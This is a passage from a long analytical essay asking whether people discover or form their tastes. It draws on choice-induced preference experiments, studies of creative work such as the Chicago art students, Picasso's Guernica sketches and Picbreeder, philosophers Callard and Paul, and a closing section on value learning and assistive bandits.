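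Researchers have since used this control and others. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, review several adaptations of the method and conclude that the effect is real and can last a long time. In one experiment they describe, people pressed one of two keys to choose between two hidden holiday destinations, which they saw only afterwards. Chance determined which destination each person "chose", so the choice couldn't reveal an existing preference. Their later ratings still shifted in favour of the destination they had "chosen". In a 2021 meta-analysis, Hadar Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman pooled studies designed to exclude Chen and Risen's artefact and still found an effect of choice on ratings.

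### Learning from one's own choices

The surviving effect rules out the idea that choices merely reveal preferences people already know, but it is compatible with the discovery model, because people may treat their choices as evidence about themselves. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in his self-perception theory that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would, when their inner signs of those attitudes are weak or ambiguous. For example, someone who notices that she always takes the window seat may conclude that she likes a view.

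Suppose a woman can't say whether she would prefer Lisbon or Athens. She thinks her favourite would be worth 8 to her and the other city 6, with even odds on which is which, so she rates both at 7. Asked to choose, she picks Lisbon on a feeling she can't explain. If she believes that choosing this way gets her real favourite three times out of four, she should now think it 75% likely that she prefers Lisbon. She then rates Lisbon at 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6, or 7.5, and Athens at 6.5. Her ratings now differ by a point, although her first ratings contained no error and her tastes haven't changed.

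This kind of learning would pass Chen and Risen's test, because someone in the control group has made no choice to learn from when she gives her second rating. It also satisfies the martingale condition. Before she chooses, she is as likely to pick Athens as Lisbon, so she expects her later rating for Lisbon to average 7, the same as her rating now.

The blind choices are harder to explain this way. Chance picked the destination, so the key she pressed was no evidence about her tastes, and a careful learner would ignore it. But people are bad at knowing why they chose something, so she may not have ignored it. In a study that Hornsby and Love describe, shoppers picked their favourite of two jams, the experimenters secretly switched the jars, and the shoppers then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Someone who thinks a hunch guided her finger to Lisbon may mistakenly raise her estimate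 of how much she would like it, while her taste stays the same.

When she rates a holiday she hasn't taken, she is only predicting how much she would enjoy it. To find out whether choosing changed her taste, the researchers would have to measure how much she enjoyed each city on visiting it, and compare her with people for whom chance had picked the other city. If she had only drawn a false conclusion about herself, she would enjoy Lisbon no more than they did. The persistence of the effect doesn't show that her taste changed, because a mistaken belief can also last for years if nothing corrects it.

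Hornsby and Love think that people's choices change their preferences as well as informing them about themselves. In their model, a person has an ideal point, which is her preferred level of each attribute, and weights for how much attention she pays to each attribute. She is more likely to choose an option the closer it is to her ideal point, and differences count for more on attributes she pays more attention to. After each choice, the ideal point and the weights both shift to make her more likely to choose the same option if it comes up again, regardless of whether she enjoyed it or was disappointed.

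In one simulation, an agent made 10,000 choices between two kinds of option that were alike on one attribute and different on another, like two beers with a similar taste and different-coloured labels. The agent began with middling preferences and paid equal attention to both attributes. A few early choices happened to favour one kind, and the agent ended with a strong preference for it. It also came to give more weight to the attribute on which the two kinds differed. Different early choices could presumably have led to the opposite preference. This is a pure case of goal formation, because the agent had no hidden favourite to discover.

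Two experiments with people matched the model's predictions. In the first, people designed a toy robot and then saw an unfamiliar pattern on its back. They came to prefer that pattern to others, especially if it set their robot clearly apart from the alternative. In the second, people chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. When their candidate later revealed a view on a subject like abortion or immigration, they became more likely to agree with it, whether the view was traditionally left-wing or right-wing.

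Self-perception explains these results less easily than it explains the ordinary free-choice effect, because choosing a candidate who likes cats gives voters little evidence that they have always favoured restrictions on immigration. But the voters may have been learning from the candidate, since people often give weight to the opinions of someone they have decided to support. They may also have wanted to appear consistent. The robot experiment avoids politics, but people in it may still have taken the pattern as a clue to what goes well with a design they already liked.

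The simulation leaves out the taste of the beer. A drinker who has wrongly inferred from her early choices that she loves one brand gets evidence against this each time she drinks it. If she still ends up enjoying that brand more than an otherwise identical drinker does who started on the other brand by chance, her choices have changed her taste as well as her belief about it.

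## What has been found about creative work?

Unlike someone who tries two beers or chooses between two posters, a painter has to make her options before she can judge them, and she often can't picture them in advance. Most research on creative work therefore asks whether artists start with a picture of the finished work. According to the discovery model, the painter of the 24 studies had one goal throughout but no such picture on the first morning. Evidence that an artist had no picture of the result counts against the model only if it also shows that she had no higher-order goal, such as making what she would like best.

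### Correcting a work without foreseeing it

In 1958 the philosopher Vincent Tomas argued that a creative artist can't aim at the finished work, because if she could already envisage it, her creative activity would be complete (summarised in Gaut and Livingston, *The Creation of Art*, 2003). Yet artists correct themselves as they work. A painter who scrapes off a patch of green because it is wrong seems to be applying a standard, and Tomas asked how she can do this without foreseeing the result.

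Tomas answered that inspiration in effect kicks the artist when she goes wrong, so she tries something else and hopes not to be kicked again. He thought that whatever kicks her is already there. His account is much like a bandit problem and fits the discovery model well. But a taste that formed last week could kick her just as hard, and she couldn't tell from the kick how long she had had that taste.

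A painter who knows her own tastes may still be unable to foresee her picture. Gaut and Livingston report Harold Osborne's argument that a work's aesthetic qualities depend on its other qualities, but that we can't deduce them from those qualities by any rule. If the painter can't work out from a list of colours and shapes whether a picture will look serene, she has to paint it to find out, and her uncertainty is about the picture rather than herself.

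The philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought that an artist starts with an emotion she feels only as an obscure disturbance, and finds out what it is by expressing it. On his view, she can't set out to write a tragedy, because she would then have a definite emotional result in mind. He treats the emotion as something she discovers, but she never saw the original feeling clearly, so she can't compare it with the one she has at the end. Making the work may have produced the emotion she believes it revealed.

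Monroe Beardsley argued in 1965 that a work grows from an "inceptive element", such as a phrase or a patch of colour. After that, the unfinished work guides each step, because the artist can see what it lacks and what she could do with it. He rejected Collingwood's theory, along with any other in which an earlier impulse controls the work, and denied that the artist steers towards an end she foresees.

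This account is compatible with all four models in the earlier two-by-two table. Throughout a game, a chess player wants to win, but her next move depends on the position. In the same way, a painter with a fixed goal will respond to the state of her canvas. Beardsley rejected the idea of an earlier impulse that determines what the work will be like. This doesn't rule out a fixed goal of making what she will like best, because that goal leaves open what the work will be like.

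The goal-formation model depends on the stronger claim that the unfinished work also creates the standard by which the painter judges it. If she happens to start with a hard black line, she may come to want a severe picture, which she would never have wanted had she started with a soft line. Analysing what it means to create something can't settle whether this happens.

### Art students and a table of objects

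In the 1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi watched students draw at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. They distinguished presented problems, where the problem, method and solution are already known, from discovered problems, which people must formulate themselves. They wanted to know whether students who treated a drawing as a discovered problem produced more original work.

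Their 1971 paper, reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014), describes the experiment. Thirty-one male students came to a studio one at a time and found 27 objects on a table, including grapes, an antique book, a velvet hat and a gearshift. Each student arranged any objects he liked on a second table and drew until he felt he had finished. An observer took notes and photographs. Five artists and critics then rated each drawing for originality, craftsmanship and overall value, without knowing who had made it.

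The table gives the correlation between each measure of problem finding and the judges' ratings. The first three measures cover the period before the student started drawing.

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with originality | Correlation with craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects he handled | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| How rarely other students chose his objects | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| How closely he explored them, for instance by looking through the prism | 0.58 | 0.34 |
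| How late the drawing's final structure appeared | 0.08 | −0.18 |
| Changes of paper, medium or arrangement while drawing | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| How far the drawing departed from the arrangement on the table | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Students who explored more before drawing tended to produce work that the judges found original. With only 31 students, though, a correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The judges also disagreed a good deal, and one equated both originality and aesthetic value with honesty and naivety.

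The most direct measure of whether a student had the result in mind at the start is how late the drawing's final structure appeared. This had almost no correlation with originality, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. At least on timing, the 1971 figures don't support Csikszentmihalyi's recollection, in his introduction to the collected papers, that experts gave higher ratings to drawings that ended up looking nothing like their beginnings.

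The measure with the highest correlation compares the drawing with the objects on the table, not with the student's original plan. A student who had always meant to add a window would score as highly as one who thought of it halfway through. So a high score for problem finding doesn't prove that a student started without the result in mind.

The interviews are better evidence on this point. Some students said they had started with a clear idea, such as conveying the despair in Munch's paintings. Others said they let the first strokes suggest the next ones, including one who had chosen the grapes because they reminded him of summers at his uncle's vineyard. If these accounts are accurate, some students started without a fixed picture of the drawing they would make.

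The students may still have had a fixed higher-order goal, because the researchers asked them for a composition that suited them. A student with this goal who doesn't know which objects will suit him has good reason to pick up a prism, look through it and put it down again. A student whose taste is still forming might do the same. The ratings don't distinguish these cases either, since they measure what the critics liked and not what the student liked before and after drawing.

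The researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation. Sawyer reports in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that the problem finders were far more successful, and that eight of the 11 students who had done the least problem finding had left art altogether. (Sawyer also mentions a one-hour time limit, but according to the 1971 paper, there was none.) Freeman (1994) reports in *Appendix* that problem finding wasn't enough for success, and that gregarious people and those who could withstand the pressures of the art world did better.

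Social conditions mattered too. Women at the school had outscored men on creativity tests and impressed their teachers more, but 18 years later none of the women was known professionally as an artist, while at least half a dozen men were. An artist's career is therefore weak evidence of how she works, and even weaker evidence of whether she has a standing goal. She may keep exploring for years because she wants to find what she likes best, or because she enjoys exploring.

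### Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*

The psychologist Dean Simonton studied Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* to see whether he had worked from a fixed picture of the finished painting. If he had, the sketches should have approached it fairly steadily. Simonton was defending a theory, first proposed by Donald Campbell in 1960, that creators produce ideas without knowing which will prove useful and then keep the best.

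Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity*, describes Simonton's 2007 study and disputes his interpretation. Simonton took 45 numbered and dated sketches that Picasso made for a painting and separated the individual figures into 79 images. He then asked people to order these by progress towards the finished painting. Their orderings agreed closely, with a composite score of 0.85, and the results showed that Picasso had not approached the painting steadily. In one sketch, for example, a mother carries her dead child up a ladder, an idea that Picasso later dropped.

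Gabora and other critics objected that some of the apparent backtracking may only show Picasso moving from one part of the painting to another. Suppose he brings the horse 20, 50 and then 80 per cent of the way to its final form, and then does the same with the bull. Measured progress falls from 80 to 20 per cent when he switches to the bull, although neither figure moved backwards. Gabora also doubts that other people's judgements of similarity would match Picasso's, and points out that his thinking could have developed continuously between sketches that look very different.

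The series also leaves out the sketches of a painter's studio that Picasso made for the same commission before the bombing of Guernica.

The ladder is still some evidence against Picasso having a fixed picture in mind, since a painter who already knew how the mother would look would have had little reason to draw it. But it is no evidence against a fixed higher-order goal. If he wanted to make the most powerful mural he could and didn't know what would achieve this, he had good reason to try the ladder and drop it. We also can't tell whether his goal changed from how much a sketch differs from the finished painting. If he wanted something different in the first week, a sketch that now looks like a detour may have been what he wanted then.

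Gabora's main objection, made in a comment on Simonton's study (Gabora, 2007), is more relevant to goal formation. Gabora argued that evaluating one version can change the criterion for the next, so no two are ever judged by the same standard. Simonton replied that Picasso kept his old sketches and could still choose among them later. Gabora answered that Picasso would have seen them differently by then, because each new sketch changed his idea of what he was trying to achieve.

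Those changes would support the goal-formation model if they were changes in what Picasso fundamentally wanted, but Gabora's argument doesn't establish that they were. Gabora's simplest explanation for the shifting criteria is that an artist who has just rejected one idea comes to the next with that failure in mind, but an artist with fixed taste also learns this way.

Her example of the beanbag chair has the same problem. A designer can't think how to make a chair for lounging in, goes home and throws beanbags to his baby. The next day he looks at the same design and realises that a big enough beanbag would fit the shape of a whole body. He wanted a comfortable chair on both days, and on the second he had an idea of how to make one. The example would show a new goal if he had come to value shapelessness for its own sake and would now choose it over comfort.

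In Gabora's theory, an artist's conception of her task often starts out ill-defined and becomes well-defined as she works. This fits forming a goal better than discovering one, because an ill-defined aim is different from a definite aim that she doesn't yet know. Testing the theory would have required asking Picasso to rank the same sketches at several stages, and even a change in his rankings could have come from learning.

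### Breeding pictures with and without a target

Csikszentmihalyi had a similar dispute with the psychologist Herbert Simon. Simon claimed that his computer program, given the right information, could make scientific discoveries in minutes that had originally taken years, such as the elliptical paths of the planets. He concluded that creativity was just fast problem solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one, because the scientists had to work out which information mattered, while Simon gave the program that information and a method.

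In a later experiment, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of change with Picbreeder, a website where people breed images. Each image comes from a small neural network that calculates each point's brightness from its position. A user picks the images she likes from a screen, and the site makes slightly altered copies of their networks for her to choose from next. She can publish the result for other users to continue from. Stanley has described starting with another user's picture of an alien face and ending up with a car, after the eyes moved down and became wheels.

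Brian Woolley and Stanley tested whether an automatic search could find such pictures when given them as targets. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), they took images that people had bred on the site and tried to evolve them again with the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, this time selecting images for their resemblance to the target. The algorithm mostly failed to reproduce them, even over far more generations than people had needed.

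Selecting images by their resemblance to a target picture can fail because the steps towards the picture may look nothing like it. Suppose a plain oval scores 30 out of 100 for resemblance to a car and the alien face scores 20. The algorithm will keep the oval and discard the face, although the face is only a few changes away from the car. Woolley and Stanley's result is therefore evidence against searching for a picture by always choosing the images most like it. Someone with a fixed picture in mind could still do better if she knew which steps would lead there, including those that don't resemble it.

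The experiment doesn't show that people without a target would have done better at finding the same pictures. Suppose there are a thousand pictures as striking as the car, all equally easy to reach, and anyone who breeds images for long enough will find one of them. The chance that it will be the car is one in a thousand. Woolley and Stanley took their targets from pictures that people had already found, so the search had to reach one particular picture, whereas people had been free to find any good one. The experiment also replaced people with an automatic measure of resemblance, so the target was not the only difference. A cleaner test would compare people with a target to people without one, and judge both groups by how many good pictures they make.

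Picbreeder shows that a series of choices can produce an impressive result that nobody had in mind. Several people may contribute to one line of images, so the whole line need not follow any one person's goal. But each of them may have had a fixed goal of finding pictures she would like, and tastes that never changed. A user who picks the alien face because it pleases her, and later picks the car for the same reason, fits the discovery model.

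### Criteria that change during judging

People who judge a computer's output can also revise their standards as they go. Shreya Shankar and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine people who worked with language models in industry. The participants used a tool that helped them write criteria for a model's answers and grade sample answers as good or bad. They needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret old ones. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and suggest that some criteria depend on the particular outputs a person has seen, so people can't write them all in advance.

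Although the study was small, this is good evidence against a complete and fixed description of the desired result. It is much weaker evidence against a fixed higher-order goal. Suppose a shop owner asks a model for product descriptions and, after reading 20 of them, adds a rule against exclamation marks. She may have learned about the model, if she hadn't expected it to use so many. She may have learned about herself, if she had always disliked a breathless tone but had never had to say so. Or reading the calmer descriptions may have given her a new taste for restraint. In all three cases, her goal throughout could have been to get descriptions she would be happy to publish.

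When she regrades the early descriptions, she treats the new rule as a discovery if she says her first grades were mistakes, and as a change of mind if she says they were right at the time. She may be wrong about which it was, because people who acquire a standard gradually can easily believe they always held it.

### A better experiment

None of these studies shows whether people learned a standard they already had or formed a new one. The artists, users and graders mostly chose what to explore, and nobody measured their tastes on the same set of works at the beginning and the end.

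The earlier test with assigned courses could be run in the Chicago studio. Instead of letting students choose their objects, the researchers could have randomly assigned half of them to draw machine parts for a month and the other half to draw fruit and cloth. Before and after the month, every student would rate the same set of strangers' drawings, which would include both kinds of subject. If the month pushes students' tastes towards what they draw, the two groups' average ratings should move apart. Learning alone should leave both averages roughly unchanged, under the same assumptions as before.

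The same method would work for criteria drift. Researchers could randomly assign graders to different batches of output, then have everyone grade the same new batch. They would also need to give each group the other's first batch before the final grading, because two people with the same standard may write different rules if they have seen the model make different mistakes.

Testing whether a standing goal governs the work requires a different comparison. The researchers could tell half the students that they will make one drawing and the other half that they will make ten from the same objects. If the students expecting to make ten tried more unfamiliar objects on the first day, as the fruit buyers in Delaney and colleagues' study did when they had more rounds left, that would be evidence of a standing goal. It would not show whether the goal referred to tastes the students already had or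 to tastes they would develop by making the ten drawings.

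## Is there a fact of the matter when behaviour does not decide?

Suppose the discovery model and the formation models all fit the results of every feasible experiment on the painter's behaviour. One model might still be true and the others false. There might also be nothing left to disagree about, or none of the models might describe how a person comes to care about something new.

### Tastes as inner states

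Realists about tastes think there is still a fact of the matter. They hold that tastes, and beliefs about tastes, are inner states that cause a person's behaviour, and that different inner states can cause the same behaviour. On their view, two models may therefore fit everything the painter does although only one describes what went on inside her.

For example, chance might settle whether vivid work suits the painter before she starts or during her first vivid session. We can't tell which from her record, but only in the first case is it already settled on her first morning whether she would love vivid work. A realist thinks there is a fact about when her taste was settled, just as there is a fact about when a coin landed in an empty room.

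Critics may object that believing in a difference nobody can detect is pointless. Realists can reply that behaviour in experiments isn't the only evidence. They might also ask the painter, scan her brain or, if she were a software agent, read her program.

A painter's own report is weak evidence of whether her taste for strong colour formed over six weeks or was there from the start. In "The Problem of Self-Creation", a chapter of *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) describes a music lover who looks back and says, "This was what I was after all along." She can say this only because she met the music before she knew what she was after. The painter may say the same about strong colour even if her taste formed over the six weeks. Asking her on the first morning doesn't help either, since on the discovery model she doesn't yet know what she likes.

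A brain scan could provide better evidence. Suppose researchers scan a thousand painters on the first morning of a course, assign half of them to vivid work and half to muted, and find a brain response that predicts who will end up loving vivid work. If it predicts equally well in both groups, something already in the painters probably settled their tastes. If it predicts a love of vivid work only in the vivid group, it is more likely a sign of how readily people get used to strong colour. If chance settles the taste during the course, no response on the first morning can predict it. But finding no such response would prove little, because the scanner might be too crude to detect one.

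The realists' clearest case is software. Nobody can tell the urn program from the fixed-propensity program by their outputs, but anyone who reads the code can see which one stores a fixed p.

Even then, being able to predict the urn program's final taste on the first morning does not show that the taste was stored. Computers usually calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. Once someone has set the seed, the program may be certain to end with 90 per cent vivid balls if left alone. But the result still depends on the studies. If the programmer forces the first eight studies to be muted, the program will probably end with a different percentage, whereas a stored p would stay the same.

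A stored number can also be ambiguous. Suppose a program records how much enjoyment each session yields, stores an average for each style and picks the style with the higher average. After three vivid sessions that yield 8, 6 and 7, it stores a 7. This could be a belief that vivid sessions yield 7 on average, or a liking of strength 7 that the sessions have built up. The program would run the same whether the programmer named the variable "estimate" or "liking".

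A belief can be wrong, so it might help to look for something that would make the 7 wrong. Suppose a separate part of the program generates the enjoyment, and its long-run average for vivid work is 6. The 7 then looks like an overestimate. But this assumes that the program values enjoyment. Someone who thinks that a system values whatever steers its choices will say that the program values vivid work at 7, and that past enjoyment only caused the 7. Defining taste by full experience favours treating the 7 as an estimate, but we can't find that definition by reading the program.

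We could also test how the number responds to news. If someone told the program that the long-run average is 6, and the number fell to 6 without another session, it would be behaving like a belief. This simple program can't take in news, so there may be no fact about which kind of state its 7 is. There is more hope of an answer for a person, because she can.

### Tastes as a way of making sense of behaviour

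Interpretivists doubt that there is any further fact to find. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can reliably predict by treating you as a rational agent who has them. He accepted that two interpretations of a person could differ without any deeper fact making one correct. If the discovery and formation models make equally good sense of everything the painter does, an interpretivist may say that they describe the same facts in different terms, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same temperature.

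One objection to interpretivism is that tastes explain choices. If "she likes vivid work" only summarises what the painter does, it seems unable to explain why she does it. The interpretivist can answer that a good summary also covers choices she hasn't yet faced, such as whether to accept a commission for muted work. That makes the summary useful, but a realist will say it is useful because it describes a cause of her choices.

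Feelings are a harder problem for interpretivists. A painter who enjoys a picture as it progresses could make the same choices as one who enjoys it only when it is done, yet painting would surely feel different to them. But this objection is weaker when the question is whether a taste was there before the work began, because on either model the painter hasn't yet had the feelings that vivid work will give her.

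Suppose we made two copies of the painter who worked in different styles, and each came to prefer her own, even after they shared all their evidence and tried each other's style for two weeks. The discovery model implies that at least one of them is wrong about what she likes, even though she enjoys it and has the same evidence as the other. The view that their experiences gave them different tastes makes better sense of them, so an interpretivist can reach a definite verdict after all.

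The scope of that verdict depends on which behaviour counts. If only actual behaviour counts, there is a fact about how the copies got their tastes, but perhaps none about an identical painter whom nobody copied. This is hard to believe, because making a copy in another room wouldn't change how she came to like vivid work. An interpretivist can avoid the problem by also counting what the painter would have done in other circumstances. Then there is a fact about her even though nobody can run the experiment, and it is very close to the one realists believe in.

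Some disagreements remain even when we consider all possible behaviour. We could say that both copies have always had the same taste, for whatever they have practised most. Stigler and Becker might say that the copies differ in their capacity to appreciate each style, though they defended stable tastes only as a research method. An interpretivist can treat these as different descriptions of the same people, while a realist has to say that only one is correct. The interpretivist seems right about this case, because it is hard to see what inside the copies would make only one description correct.

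We also learn less from the copies about whether one goal governed the work than about where the taste came from. Each copy may have wanted all along to make whatever she would end up liking, or neither may have had that aim.

### Callard on working towards a value

Callard thinks people can work towards a value they only partly grasp, and she calls this aspiration. She rejects the choice between finding out what one already wants and getting a new want from outside. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) describes valuing something as involving believing it is good, responding to it emotionally, treating it as a source of reasons to act, and thinking that all this is warranted. An aspirant has some of this but not enough, and tries to acquire the rest.

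Callard gives two examples from her own life. She gave up vegetarianism because she wanted to be a good guest when relatives in Hungary served her meat. She calls this self-cultivation, because she already valued hospitality and tried to enjoy meat to serve that value. She also began a doctorate in classics, which she later abandoned. The only reason she could have given for starting it was that she wanted a fulfilling life. She was trying to come to like classics by translating thousands of pages, rather than trying it out like a flavour of ice cream.

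The main obstacle to this account is a dilemma that Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who was arguing against moral responsibility. It runs as follows:

1. A person's new value either follows rationally from values she already has, or it doesn't.
2. If it follows, she has only worked out the consequences of her old values and has created nothing new.
3. If it doesn't follow, she had no reason of her own to acquire it, so it came by accident or from outside influence.
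4. Therefore nobody can give herself a new value.

Suppose the painter values harmony and comes to value a certain glaze because it prevents clashes. She has only adopted a new means to the same end. If she had hated the glaze, overcoming her hatred would be a bigger change, but we would have to ask why she didn't give up harmony instead. If she kept harmony because she cared more about it, she was still acting on her old values, and if she chose on a whim, the change was an accident.

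Even if working out the consequences took her years, we can still ask how she came to value harmony, and the same dilemma applies. As we go further back, we find a child less and less able to create anything, and eventually we reach a time before she existed.

The painter fits the dilemma closely. On the discovery model, her turn to vivid work follows from her wish to make what she would like best. On the goal-formation model, it may have depended on which paints the shop had. Someone who holds the discovery model could accept the second premise and deny that the painter created a value. Callard doesn't accept this, because she thinks people regularly create new values in themselves through their own work.

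According to Callard, the two selves must be connected, so that the standards for one depend on the standards for the other, and the later self must have a value that doesn't depend on the earlier self's values. She argues that these requirements conflict only if the earlier self sets the standards for the later one, as the dilemma assumes. In her account the later self sets them, so the aspirant's early efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the person she is trying to become.

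Someone who pinches herself to stay awake at a concert shows that she doesn't yet appreciate the music. Her pinching makes sense as a response to the music's value only if she is working towards listening without needing to pinch herself. On Callard's account, the listener's present desires cause her to go to concerts, and the concerts cause her to appreciate music. Only the standard for judging those desires comes from the later self, so the account doesn't require the future to cause the past.

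The music was valuable before the learner came to appreciate it, so it may seem simpler to say that its value guides her. Callard replies that it guides her imperfectly, in a way we can understand only by reference to the full appreciation the learner is working towards. But Callard does think the value has to be there. According to *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, the next chapter of her book, we can't learn what is not there, so nobody can aspire to a pursuit that has no value at the end, such as becoming a gangster.

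This limits how far Callard's account can settle the painter's case. If strong colour has a value that the painter gradually learns to see, she is discovering that value, even though she had no existing taste for it, and she may be aspiring. If vivid and muted work are equally good and she has merely got used to one of them, she has learned nothing about value, and the goal-formation model describes her better.

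### Is a partial grasp self-uncertainty under another name?

Callard anticipates a "stubborn interlocutor" who reinterprets every example of aspiration. Callard must have seen something in classics before she enrolled, and the interlocutor says this explains her later progress just as hospitality explains her eating meat. A decision theorist could make a similar point with probabilities. On this view, a person who partly grasps the value of music thinks there is, say, a 30 per cent chance that she would love it, and goes to concerts to find out.

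Callard distinguishes aspiration from having a known but unspecific end. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may not know whether to make it exciting or relaxing, but he knows why he is finishing his work in the afternoon. An aspirant who buys a bus pass to get to her music class doesn't fully know why she is buying it, because she doesn't fully know why she is taking the class. She can't even be sure that she wants to come to value music.

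The decision theorist can answer that self-uncertainty covers this too. The student may be unsure whether she would like music, whether she would like being a person who likes it, and whether the class is worth the fare. But if she wants above all to live in the way she would like best, she still knows that she bought the pass because music might be part of that life.

Aspirants also rely on teachers to tell them whether they are doing well, and they treat boredom as a failing to overcome, whereas a learner would seem to treat it as evidence. Callard describes Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music but takes a class and subscribes to the symphony. Suppose he is a learner who starts with even odds that the music suits him, and a dull evening is three times as likely if it doesn't. After five dull evenings, the odds that it suits him are 1 to 243, and he should probably stop.

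But Bill may believe that concerts bore almost every beginner. If a dull concert has a probability of 0.95 when the music suits him and 1 when it doesn't, five dull concerts lower his confidence that it suits him only from 50 to about 44 per cent. He then has good reason to keep going and to ask a teacher what to listen for. So a patient learner and an aspirant may do the same things.

The two accounts still differ on what Bill's reasons are and what would count as his success, and more data on his concert-going won't settle the disagreement. On the discovery model, Bill's probabilities concern a taste he already has. Callard writes that on the aspirational model, a person can be at work on herself although "there is, as yet, no real you". Bill could have probabilities about the taste he will acquire, as in the fixed-aim formation model, but his reason for going to concerts would then be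 a general wish to have something he likes. Callard's aspirant goes for the sake of the music, whose value she can't yet fully see.

Other critics doubt that aspirants have the reasons Callard attributes to them. She calls these reasons "proleptic": each has one side that appeals to the person now and another that she will fully see only once she has changed. A student might listen to an opera because she has promised herself a chocolate bar at the end, while also working towards loving opera. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of the book, objects that this account replaces a partial grasp of one reason with two reasons, an ordinary one that the student has and an aspirational one that she lacks. It also argues that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them. A painter who already takes some pleasure in strong colour has an ordinary reason to use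 more of it, so we may not need proleptic reasons to explain her case.

### Paul on choosing in order to find out

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a problem for the probabilities themselves. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes what she most cares about. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both. She thinks these can include having a child or emigrating.

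In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it and love it, but they say no human can understand what it is like. She wants to choose by comparing how the two lives would feel to her. She can't know how a vampire's life would feel, so she can't give it the value she would need to compare the two lives this way.

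In a talk on the same subject, Paul makes the point with a smaller choice, between pineapple, which she likes, and durian, a strong-smelling fruit she has never tried. Some people find durian repulsive and others call it the king of fruits. Paul says the utility of eating durian is, in a sense, undefined for her.

This conflicts with the discovery model, which assumes that people can assign probabilities to how much they would like something. A natural reply is that Paul can estimate how much she would like durian without knowing what it tastes like. Suppose pineapple is worth 6 to her, and other people's reactions suggest a 30 per cent chance that durian is worth 10 and a 70 per cent chance that it is worth 1. Durian is then worth 3.7 on average, so she should have pineapple if this is her only breakfast in Thailand. If she has ten breakfasts, trying durian once and then eating whichever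 fruit she prefers gives an average total of 68.5, compared with 60 from pineapple alone.

The reply works well for choices like what to eat for breakfast. For larger choices, Paul accepts that testimony and research are informative, but thinks it is unsatisfying to decide the course of one's life from how people in general respond. She also points out that a person's values may change. Someone who is happily child-free may learn that nearly everyone like her is delighted after becoming a parent. She then knows from the evidence what her future self would value, but not whether to go by those values or her present ones.

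Paul's problem also depends on what utilities are. Khan (2021) asks whether Paul's version of decision theory leads to this problem and focuses on her view that utilities are psychologically real. If a utility is a psychological state that requires imagining the experience, Paul may have no utility for durian. An interpretivist would say that she has one if she is consistently willing to choose durian at some odds and refuse it at others.

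Paul proposes choosing according to whether we want to discover who we will become. This is a higher-order goal, because it concerns what one will like and care about in the future. Callard likewise reads a suggestion at the end of Paul's book as a higher-order preference for new preferences. She objects that this preference is "promiscuous", because it would be a reason to have a child and also a reason to emigrate. Someone more curious about one of those lives could still use it to choose, but she would need some idea of what made that life more interesting.

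The wish to find out differs from the goal in the discovery model. Finding out is worth nothing to the discovering painter in her last session, because she has no later choices to improve. Someone who follows Paul's proposal values finding out for its own sake. If it is worth more than 2.3 to her, the difference between 6 and 3.7, she should order durian even at her only breakfast. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes Paul's remark that choices which lead to hardship "are not without revelation".

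The goal does not have to be fixed, either. Someone who makes a choice to discover who she will become needs that wish only when she chooses, and the experience may remove it. A new parent, for example, may have no further interest in becoming someone else. If the painter kept the wish for all six weeks, one goal could have guided her work while experience created her taste. But she made eight more vivid studies in the last fortnight, when she had little left to find out about vivid work. The wish to find out explains those eight less well than it explains her early experiments. She more likely made them because she had come to want vivid pictures.

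## What turns on the choice for systems that learn human values?

The painter can finish her pictures without settling whether she discovered her taste for vivid work or formed it, but a system that orders her paints or suggests her next study can't ignore the question as easily. Such systems rely on value learning, which means inferring what people want from what they do or say in order to act on it.

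### Helping someone who is still finding out

Suppose first that the discovery model is true. Chan and colleagues study how much a robot could help someone who doesn't yet know what she likes. In their assistive bandit, a person and a robot share one set of arms. In each round she asks for an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and she sees which arm it pulled and what reward she got. The robot sees her requests but never her rewards. The aim is to keep her regret low.

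The robot could easily help the painter if she already knew her tastes and only occasionally asked for the wrong arm. It could always pull the arm she had asked for most often. If she asks for the best arm a fraction f* of the time and for another arm a fraction f, that other arm adds at most d/(√f* − √f)² to her expected regret, where d is the gap between their average rewards. Suppose she asks for vivid work 80 per cent of the time and muted work 20 per cent, and a vivid study is worth 0.4 more to her on average. Her expected total regret is then at most 2, however many rounds she plays. If she were still learning her tastes, no strategy in an ordinary bandit could guarantee such a limit, because for every strategy there are problems on which her regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

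The same robot can fail a person who is still learning what she likes. Suppose vivid work would suit the painter better, but her first few vivid studies disappoint her by bad luck. If she always asks for whatever has gone best so far, she now asks for muted work. The robot counts her requests, finds more for muted work, and gives her that. Neither of them tries vivid work again. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can get stuck permanently, and her average regret then never falls to zero.

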